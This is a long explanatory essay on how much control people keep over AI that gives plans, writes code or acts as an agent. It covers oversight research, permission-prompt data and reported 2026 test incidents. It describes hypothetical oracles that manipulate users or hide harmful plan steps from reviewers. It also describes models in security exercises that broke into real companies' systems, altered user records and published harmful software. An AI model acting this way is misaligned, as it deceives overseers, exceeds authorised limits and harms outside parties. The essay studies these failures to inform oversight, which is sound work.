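Karnofsky believed that almost all software keeps calculation separate from execution, so programmers could leave out the execution. If a tool needed more data, it could output a description of what to collect, and people could collect it.

With a tool of this kind, the user alone decides whether to follow the plan. Several readers doubted this would last, because people already let software fly planes and trade shares when it is faster or better than they are.

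### Planning oracles

Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He called Karnofsky's proposal a planning oracle and accepted that it might be the best design. He objected that "just show the plan" sounds simple only in English, because a programmer would have to supply four things that nobody knew how to build: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world that predicts the effects of actions, a way to find good plans without trying them all, and a way to explain the result.

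Even Google Maps can't check every route, so the route it shows depends partly on the shortcuts in its search. Harder problems need much more than shortcuts. Researchers spent about 15 years proving that some positions of a Rubik's cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 finding a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Yudkowsky concluded that an oracle able to beat human planners, unlike Google Maps, would have to do original research and write its own programs.

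Explanations are also difficult. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as claimed. That example is somewhat dated, since AlphaFold 2 can now predict the shapes of many proteins, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it. But doctors could not learn from the protein's shape what it does to a patient over ten years.

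Asking for plans that people can understand can still produce harmful answers. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader in which a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will understand this answer, despair and commit suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

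In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong argued that nearly all of the difficulty lies in the summary. A real plan might consist of an algorithm to run, a laboratory to fund and an email to send to a politician, so readers would depend on the AI's summary to understand the plan's overall effect. They couldn't train the AI by choosing the best summaries, because they wouldn't understand the plans being summarised. They could test it on small problems and make spot checks, but neither would guarantee an honest summary of a plan that changes the whole world.

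Having people carry out a plan by hand seems to offer some protection, because they would soon stop if the first steps were to kill Abdul and then Beatrice. Armstrong replied that an AI searching for plans that succeed would take this into account and favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

Whether it would do so depends on what it scores. Suppose an AI is choosing among three plans to cure a disease, and the disease remains if people reject the plan:

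| Plan | Chance of a cure if people carry it out | Chance that they carry it out | Chance of a cure if the AI shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expensive programme, honestly described | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| A cheaper programme, honestly described | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| The expensive programme, described as cheap | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |

The false description gains an AI nothing if it scores plans by what would happen if people carried them out, but the AI will choose that description if it scores plans by what would happen if it showed them to people. Karnofsky's tool seems to use the first kind of score, although a reader pointed out that the prediction step in his sketch could mean either. An AI using the first kind will often recommend plans that nobody follows. Users who get tired of this and ask for plans that will work in practice are asking for the second kind.

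### The danger in the search

A later argument leaves the AI's motives out altogether. It comes from *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the blogger Raemon's partly fictionalised account of a conversation with John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. It has five steps:

1. Someone asks an oracle for a plan to do something very hard, such as curing cancer.
2. Of all the possible plans that would work, most involve gathering resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult task.
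3. Human values are complicated, so most ways of gathering resources and power conflict with them.
4. A search that selects plans only for being likely to work will therefore probably return a harmful one.
5. This is true whoever carries out the plan, so the danger lies in the search and not in an AI that acts.

The third step is to estimate what share of plans would be acceptable. Suppose an acceptable plan must meet 30 independent yes-or-no conditions, such as leaving the water supply alone. If the search ignores these conditions and a plan is as likely to fail each one as to meet it, only about one plan in a billion will be acceptable.

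The count matters less if the search favors some working plans over others. A system that has learned from medical research will tend to propose trials and drug screens, because that is what people write about. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest for a search that goes well beyond what people have already thought of. Since people have failed to find a cure, finding one might require that kind of search.

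Raemon imagines a thoughtful but slightly too optimistic researcher who replies, "I'll just inspect the plans". The researcher would have to recognise the harmful ones, and might have to read a very large number of plans before finding a good one. Wentworth thinks many people picture an oracle that offers 100 plans, about half of them reasonable.

The difference matters even for an excellent reader. Suppose she approves every good plan and catches 99% of the bad ones. If half the plans are good, about 99% of those she approves will be good. If only one plan in 1,000 is good, 100,000 plans include 100 good ones and 99,900 bad ones. She approves all 100 good plans and 999 bad ones, so about 91% of the plans she approves are bad.

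The researcher could instead train the oracle to produce only plans that seem reasonable. Raemon worries that this might select for plans that hide their harmful parts. The reader would then see fewer obviously bad plans, but the remaining bad ones would be harder to catch.

### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, answered by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks and asking whether the argument still worked:

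| Task | Does the argument work? |
|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly not |
| Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely not |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not |
| Found a billion-dollar company, cure cancer, found a ten-trillion-dollar company, take over the USA, or solve the alignment problem | An open question |
| Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument |

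The argument has the same structure in every row, so it needs another reason to group curing cancer with the galaxy row rather than the chess row. Ngo couldn't find one in the dialogue.

One possible reason is that people need a lot of agency to cure cancer, meaning they have to pursue a goal persistently in the world. Ngo replied that people are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why they lose at chess to programs with hardly any agency. Such programs might also be better than people at curing cancer. He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line between safe and dangerous tasks seemed to fall between what most people can do and what Einstein could.

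Other readers suggested that a task becomes dangerous when it is both difficult and closely tied to the real world. Ngo agreed that this made sense but asked why the line should fall at that level rather than at tasks half or ten times as difficult. One reader argued that even chess would be dangerous for a sufficiently powerful AI, which might drug its grandmaster opponent. Ngo replied that such an AI would be dangerous whatever anyone asked it to do, whereas he was asking how much agency the *first* AI able to do a task would have.

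He hoped that the first AI able to do groundbreaking science would be much better at science than at taking over the world. Evolution selected people strongly for gaining power and hardly at all for doing physics, so an AI with different training might have the opposite strengths. He accepted that this would stop helping once systems became capable enough to easily take over the world, even if it wasn't what they did best.

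Computers could already beat grandmasters when he wrote his list. AI has done one more task on it since then, when a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. People haven't agreed on a test for the poem, and one reader remarked that it might be easier for an AI to manipulate people into praising its work than to write like Shakespeare. Nobody has cured cancer or solved the alignment problem with AI.

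The proof supports Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis. It shows that an AI can help solve an extremely hard problem without a disaster, so difficulty alone doesn't make a task dangerous. But it doesn't show that the AI had little agency, or that the same AI would be safe if someone asked it for a plan. It also does little to settle Ngo's dispute with Yudkowsky, who had already allowed for an AI of this kind.

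### From theorems to experiments

In an online conversation in September 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that his view of intelligence allowed for an AI that was superhuman at formal proofs but not agentic. He thought science was more dangerous, partly because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI doing science must model that world. Designing an experiment is also a form of planning, because it means searching for a set-up whose results will distinguish between hypotheses.

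That makes proving theorems the least dangerous task, analysing data that someone else has collected more dangerous, and doing active science the most dangerous. Ngo's example of the middle case was analysing a file of results from a particle collider. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI with no influence over its data might be safer than an active scientist, but he doubted that it could do anything important enough to protect the world from more dangerous AIs.

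This order gives part of the reason Ngo found missing. A cure for cancer would probably need new experiments and trials on patients, which puts it further along than the Riemann hypothesis by every measure. But the order doesn't show where the danger begins. Ngo thought influence over the world was a matter of degree and that an AI could have only a little. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the abilities behind it. He compared the problem to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, when almost everything it learns about driving one applies to the other.

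Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about whether writing a plan down is safer than acting on it. Yudkowsky asked what difference it would make if people read an AI's DNA sequences and retyped them into an email, instead of letting the AI send them straight to the laboratory. If people retype whatever they receive, it makes no difference, for the same reason that advice has the same effect as action when people follow it fully. Ngo suggested training an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be enough to kill them if the AI was designing microscopic machines.

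Active science is also a problem for the plan itself, which by definition is complete before the first step. A commenter on Raemon's dialogue pointed out that such a plan needs instructions for every possible result. Twenty experiments with three possible results each would create about 3.5 billion paths. An oracle could shorten the plan by adding "then ask me again", which turns it into a policy, or by telling people to build another AI to run the project, in which case the other AI is the one that has to be safe. The commenter wasn't sure that curing cancer would require this, since a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

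### Scientist AI

In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to have scientific ability without agency. It would develop theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would have no lasting goals, and its only "actions" would be to calculate probabilities. The paper acknowledges that agency comes in degrees, so the design limits both goals and actions as a precaution.

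The proposal also explains how someone could undo this. They could ask Scientist AI what to do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and keep feeding it the results. This turns a non-agentic AI into an agent, and the proposal relies on technical safeguards, security and law to prevent it. A fixed plan involves only the first two steps, because no results go back to the AI.

Readers disagreed about how much agency the plan alone reintroduces. One argued that the AI becomes an agent if anyone acts on its advice in any way. Another gave the example of a program that rates chess moves, which becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-rated moves. Choosing a gate by comparing damage forecasts works the same way.

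A defender of the general approach replied that an agent is worrying because it chooses its outputs for their effects, and will change them to get the same effect if people respond differently. An oracle that chooses its answers because they are true doesn't do that, even if people act on those answers. The defender thought asking for a plan was much less worrying than connecting the AI to the world in a loop.

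That defence works well for the question "how likely is this treatment to succeed?" but less well for "what should we do to cure cancer?", because an answer to the second question is good only if it leads to a cure. Even if the AI reports each plan's chances honestly, someone or something still has to search for plans that lead to the desired result, and Wentworth's argument applies to that search.

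*AI Safety* (2026), a later description of the design, places the search outside the predictor. A separate program, called a scaffold, receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts what each action would do, and another layer of software blocks the action if the forecast exceeds a safety limit. Bengio and colleagues say that their safety argument covers the predictor itself and doesn't rule out using it as part of an agentic system.

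Asking for plans therefore does bring agency back, but where people can more easily see and restrict it. The predictor replaces Raemon's optimistic researcher in checking the plans and rejecting the bad ones. It could check far more plans than a person could, but the scaffold could also produce far more. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and the scaffold keeps revising until something passes, 5,000 harmful attempts would produce about five approvals.

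### How well people check plans

The reader who caught 99% of bad plans was hypothetical, but *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested real people on tasks much easier than curing cancer. The study gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. An AI assistant based on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were good and three had faults.

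Some participants could edit the plans, and some could approve or correct each action as the assistant worked. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. These are the results for the two groups that could read the plans but not edit them:

| Task | Plan | Participants who distrusted it | Correct results when it ran automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Faulty | 11% and 20% | 0% |
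| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 21% and 11% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 10% and 3% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Good | 6% and 3% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Good | 13% and 16% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 19% and 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted about 13% of the faulty plans and about 13% of the good ones. Readers who reject good and bad plans at the same rate don't raise the share of good plans among those they approve. If one plan in 1,000 is good to begin with, one in 1,000 of the approved plans will be good.

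The averages make the participants' judgment look slightly worse than it was, because a faulty plan could still work. The assistant usually paid the credit card bill correctly, for example, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The currency task is a clearer test because the assistant always missed one of the two exchanges. The plan for this task put both into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. At least 80% of people in each group still trusted the plan. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

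Letting people edit the plan raised the share of correct results on the currency task from zero to only 10% in one group and 13% in the other. Editing also damaged good plans. When the assistant worked automatically, it set the alarms correctly 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% of the time when people had been able to edit it.

The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones write better plans. Experts may do better as well, as the physicians did when they adapted poor advice about sepsis. But these faults were ordinary mistakes, and nobody had selected the plans for their ability to win a reader's approval. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss faults in a tidy-looking plan, but it doesn't show how often experts would miss a dangerous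 one.

Supervising the steps sometimes worked better than reading the plan. The plan for the Japan trip was good, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could approve or correct each action, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%. But as He and colleagues point out, people who noticed during the currency task that the plan had left out an exchange couldn't add it, because the assistant didn't allow new steps once it had started.

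## Executable code: programs run after little or no review

People carrying out a plan by hand can make a decision at every step, but with a program they usually make only one, which is to run it. By 2026, AI was writing most of the new code at Google and Anthropic, so how much control people there keep depends heavily on how well they review it. Evidence suggests that developers often push back on plans and finished code but approve individual commands almost automatically.

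### Clearing out old logs

Suppose the floodgate computer keeps its logs, daily records of water levels and gate movements, in one folder, and the disk is nearly full. An AI system could give the river manager a written instruction to open the folder and delete every log more than 30 days old. It could also give her a two-line script:

```
cd /data/gate-logs
find . -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete
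```

The first line moves to the folder. The second searches it for files whose names end in ".log" and deletes those that haven't changed for more than 30 days. The files don't go into a recycle bin, so the manager would need a backup to recover them.

On most days, the instruction and the script have the same result. They differ when something unusual has happened:

| Situation | A person following the instruction | The script |
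|---|---|---|
| The disk with the folder is offline | Can't find the folder and stops | Fails at the first line, then deletes old logs in whatever folder the manager started it from |
| An old file has the name "flood-inquiry-keep.log" | Sees the name and asks someone | Deletes the file |
| The computer's clock has jumped ahead by a year | Sees last week's date on a file and keeps it | Deletes every log from before the jump |

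A programmer can add checks for such cases. Changing the first line to `cd /data/gate-logs || exit` makes the script stop if the folder is missing. But someone has to think of each check in advance, whereas a person doing the task by hand can stop for a reason nobody anticipated.

That advantage depends on the person paying attention. With 4,000 files to delete, most people would select a long list and press delete without reading every name. They might also include a recent file by mistake, which the script would not do as long as the clock was right.

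### From a fixed list to a policy

Some scripts are much easier to check than others. The command `rm january.log february.log` is a fixed plan to delete two named files, so the manager can see everything it will do. The script above selects files by age, so its effect depends on what is in the folder when it runs. She can still preview the result by replacing `-delete` with `-print`, which lists the matching files without deleting them. If nothing changes before the real run, that list gives her a fixed plan to check.

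A third script could check the disk every ten minutes and delete the oldest logs until the disk is no more than 90% full. Because it acts on fresh observations, it is a policy, and she can't get a complete list of deletions beforehand. It might work well for months. But if someone starts storing video on the same 100 GB disk, and files other than logs reach 90 GB, the script will delete every log, including today's.

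A program with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions can also run in about a million different ways, so its reviewer has to judge a set of rules instead of reading a sequence of steps. Code therefore has no single place in the usual order of query types, because it can be as predictable as a plan or as open-ended as a policy, depending on what it contains.

### Who writes the code and who decides

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports several figures that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has given for the share of the company's new code that AI generates. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) presents the latest figure alongside a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures for code that the company merged into its shared codebase.

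| Code | Period | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Google | October 2024 | 25% |
| New code at Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Before February 2025 | A few percent |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Code by Sonar's respondents | 2025 | 42% by their own estimate, including code that AI "significantly assisted" |

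These figures count different things, so they show a rapid rise more reliably than they show which company uses AI most. They also measure who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. Google's engineers review the AI's code before approving it, and Anthropic's engineers direct Claude and review its work.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on that model, similarly found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but humans remained involved. An engineer who types nothing but rejects two designs and asks for a third has kept a lot of control, possibly more than one who types half of a program and accepts the other half unread.

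OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people set priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a system. Reviewers still have many mistakes to catch. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

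Review also gets harder as the amount of code grows. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer spent 45 minutes a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024, reading all of them at the same pace would now take six hours. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change for bugs before anyone can merge it. The company tested this automated review on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

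Reviewers at other companies seem to examine code before approving it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revisions. If approval had become a formality, reviews would probably have become quicker and drawn fewer comments. However, these results don't show how many faults reviewers missed, and agents may have given them more to object to.

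### Permission prompts

Code review usually happens before a company starts relying on a change. But an agent also runs commands on the developer's computer as it works, and some of these can do damage immediately. Claude Code originally asked the user by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

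Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, and can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, enough to tire of the prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of prompts, and concludes that human approval is not working as a meaningful safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

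A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when deciding what Claude should do next.

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files as easily as a direct command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

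People also approve less by hand as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki, which summarises an Anthropic study from early 2026, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with at least 750. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's own text, notes that everyone started with manual approval, so some of the rise may come from users gradually adjusting the settings to suit themselves rather than from growing trust.

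Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for people with only ten sessions. They seem to have replaced some approvals with watching and stepping in. That can work for long tasks, the very longest of which ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026. It wouldn't help with the log script, which would probably finish before anyone could stop it.

### A test with dangerous commands

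Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people notice bad commands. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

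The company also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky, makes the decision instead of the user. We can work out the full breakdown from the published totals:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

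The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. The experiment also tested single commands, and someone who reviews a finished program usually has more time and context, so the 13.6% figure doesn't measure the share of faults that people find in AI-written code.

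Data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

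In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can switch back, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The change may well make the tool safer, but users now delegate more control, because they leave most of the checking to AI as well as the work. They may lose little control in practice, since they were already approving 97% of the prompts.

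### When approval is a formality

Requiring approval keeps a person in control only if they would refuse a bad request. In the experiment, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and about 95% late in a session. They had formal authority over each command but very little real authority, because most of the dangerous commands the agent requested would have run.

The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do better with fewer, larger decisions, though nobody has shown that users reject the right plans. Some companies have moved human review to the end of the job. At Nuro, for example, agents work overnight in auto mode and engineers review the finished changes in the morning.

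Others decide case by case. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each item himself. He is one enthusiastic user in a company's own publicity, but his habit makes sense because it saves his attention for work that affects other people.

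Checking only the finished work is enough if every earlier step can be undone. If the agent deleted the floodgate logs while preparing a change, rejecting the change won't bring them back. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

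The river manager could apply the same idea to her two-line script. She could use `-print` to list the files, copy them to another disk, and only then run the version that deletes them. Reading that list for ten minutes would probably give her more control than approving 50 separate commands, as long as she knows which logs matter.

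## Interactive policies: agents that acted on real systems during tests

When the river manager approves a policy, she approves gate openings that nobody has chosen yet, so she can't check them in advance the way she can read a list of files before a script deletes them. In 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models received a task, worked on it for hours without supervision, and ended up breaking into the systems of real organisations.

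### Ten decisions about one gate

Suppose the manager must decide ten times whether to open or close a gate, and between decisions a gauge shows whether the river is above a red line. A plan lists ten actions, but a policy lists 1,023, because it needs an action for every possible sequence of readings so far. That means one action for the first decision, two for the second, four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth.

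With two actions to choose from each time, there are 1,024 possible plans, while the number of possible policies has 308 digits. Each run of a policy still moves the gate through one of the same 1,024 sequences that a plan could have set out, but the policy can choose the movements in response to the river.

Some policies are still easy to check. "Open the gate if the river is above the red line, and otherwise close it" covers all 1,023 situations in one sentence, and the manager can decide whether she agrees with it. If a language model controlled the gate, she couldn't check its policy this way, because nobody can write out in advance how the model would respond to every situation.

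### Asking again after every move

People can also create a policy unintentionally by asking an oracle for one step at a time. In the discussion of the plan to cure cancer, one reader returned to Ngo's chess example and asked what plan an oracle could give someone who wants to beat a grandmaster. Black has 20 legal replies to White's first move. If Black always had 20, a full plan for White's first ten moves would need about 540 billion instructions. The useful answer is much shorter. The oracle gives one pawn move and tells the person to look at the board after the opponent replies, then ask again.

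Each answer recommends one move, but together the answers form a policy because each move depends on the game so far. This holds even if the oracle keeps no memory of earlier questions, since the position on the board contains nearly everything it needs. The player observes the board and moves the pieces.

The player can refuse any move, but she sees only one at a time. The reader imagined an oracle that looks for whatever is most likely to win and allows for the risk that she will make a mistake later. It tells her to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, then come back for more advice. She would probably see nothing wrong with such a polite question, but the grandmaster realises that the oracle knows about an affair he had there, and he tries to lose as gracefully as he can.

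Ngo accepted that a more agentic system would do better at such tasks, but thought that a system could do very well without such scheming. Ordinary chess programs are evidence for his view, since they beat grandmasters while choosing only among legal moves. An oracle that can give any advice in words has far more options, and if it is asked again after each step, it can adjust its advice to what has happened.

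### How much observation can add

Engineers have a way to measure what a controller gains by observing. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, used entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of each possible state $x$, and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that certainly shows heads has an entropy of 0. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

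$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the uncertainty a closed-loop controller removes. On the right, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most uncertainty any action could remove without an observation, and $I(X;C)$ is the information the controller has about the state when it acts. Each bit of information from observation therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than open-loop control could.

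Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin under a cup, and a controller that wants heads can only leave the coin as it is or turn it over:

| What the controller observes | Final chance of heads | Uncertainty left | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it always does the same thing | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The coin, with a 10% chance of misreading it | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
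| The coin, perfectly | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The controller in the first row can do nothing useful, because turning over an unknown coin gives another unknown coin. In the other two rows, the controller makes full use of its observation, removing exactly as much uncertainty as it has information.

If the controller could also pick up the coin and put it down heads up, it would remove the full bit without looking, so observation would add nothing. Similarly, a manager who can shut every gate at once doesn't need a clever policy to keep water out of the channels.

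Controllers can also fail to benefit from what they observe. Suppose the coin starts with a 90% chance of heads and the controller still misreads it 10% of the time. The reading provides about 0.21 bits of information about the coin. But if the controller always acts on its reading, the coin ends up heads 90% of the time, the same as if the controller had left it alone.

The open-loop term needs some care, as Touchette and Lloyd explained in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). It has to be the best result from any starting uncertainty, not just the one the controller actually faces. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the controller can pull one of two levers:

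- Lever A sends a ball in cup 1 or 2 to cup 1, and leaves a ball in cup 3 or 4 alone.
- Lever B sends a ball in cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, moves a ball in cup 1 to cup 3, and leaves a ball in cup 2 alone.

Pulling either lever blindly removes only half a bit. But if the controller first learns which pair of cups the ball is in, it can choose the lever that puts the ball in cup 1, which removes all 2 bits. One bit of observation has therefore improved the result by one and a half bits. The bound still holds because lever A can remove a whole bit without further observation when the ball is known to be in cup 1 or 2. A small observation can make a large difference if the controller uses it to choose between powerful actions.

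Observation matters most in unstable systems. Touchette and Lloyd also studied the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic sequences of numbers. Small uncertainties grow at every step, so a controller that observes nothing can't hold the value in place. If each step adds one bit of uncertainty and the controller's actions can't remove any without observation, it must observe at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. In their simulation, a feedback controller held the value near 0.74 from step 50 to step 150, and the value became chaotic again as soon as the controller switched off. A fixed plan for a long task in a changing environment goes out of date for similar reasons, so people have good reason to want a policy instead.

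However, the bound is a poor measure of how much control an AI agent has. It applies to a single action. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for many steps is very weak because it leaves out the connections between earlier observations and later actions. That version guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome the controller brings about. A controller that always sets the coin to tails removes as much uncertainty as one that always sets it to heads, even if the person wanted heads.

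Still, the result helps explain what people hand over when they approve a policy. Any advantage a policy has over a plan comes from observations made after the approval. The manager could use those observations herself by reading the gauges and deciding again each time, but if she approves live control on Monday, the AI will decide what Tuesday's readings mean.

### Four incidents during security tests

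The incidents Anthropic described began as capture-the-flag exercises, which the company uses to test its models' hacking skills. A model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A mistake in the set-up had actually left them connected to the internet.

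| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a route to the internet early on | Published harmful software in a public library, and entered a security company's live database | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically partway through | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
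| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the flag on the intended target | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, then copied and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |

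Each of the seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The models alternated between written reasoning and actions, and no person sent a message in between. In the Mythos 5 run, the model took about 1,900 actions in response to a single request.

Anthropic had approved the task of finding the flag, but not publishing software or attacking outside companies, and it could hardly have reviewed those steps beforehand. Mythos 5 chose its approach only after reading a document it came across during the exercise, so a list of actions written at the start could not have included that approach.

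Anthropic's July report on the first three incidents describes the exercise as open-ended, with no set method, and none of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. In the floodgate example, the equivalent would be asking for dry fields without saying which channels belong to someone else.

Three of the incidents began when the model could no longer make progress as Anthropic had intended. Nobody had told the research model what to do if its target disappeared. When Anthropic replayed that run with an added option to end an impossible task without a penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for giving up, but it didn't work because of another mistake in the set-up. The model tried to stop eight times during the run and kept looking for the flag in the meantime.

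### Permission for a task and permission for an action

Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a model treating approval for a task as approval for actions that nobody approved. Its written reasoning described the company as real, and when Anthropic paused the run and asked, the model said so 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. It inferred this from the company's name and from being able to reach the website from the exercise. When Anthropic asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that the permission did not cover such a system.

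Anthropic then changed parts of the transcript and reran the model from those points:

| What Anthropic added | How often the model went on to interact with the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behavior, but explicit limits made a large difference. This suggests the asker could have kept much more control over this model by specifying what it was not allowed to touch. After the notice, most of the model's remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages.

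Clearer instructions might have helped Mythos 5 less, because it handled evidence about its surroundings badly. When Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified only 1% as signs of the real internet, and it interpreted most of what it observed as part of the simulation. Closed-loop control lets a system correct its mistakes only if the system responds sensibly to what it observes.

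In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models described the internet as simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The set-up errors mattered, and falsely telling the models that they had no internet access made their conclusions more understandable. But a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it described as real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

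The choice of model also made a large difference. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often it would occur in normal use. But the same kind of request led to very different actions depending on the model, as we would expect if the request leaves most of the choices to the model.

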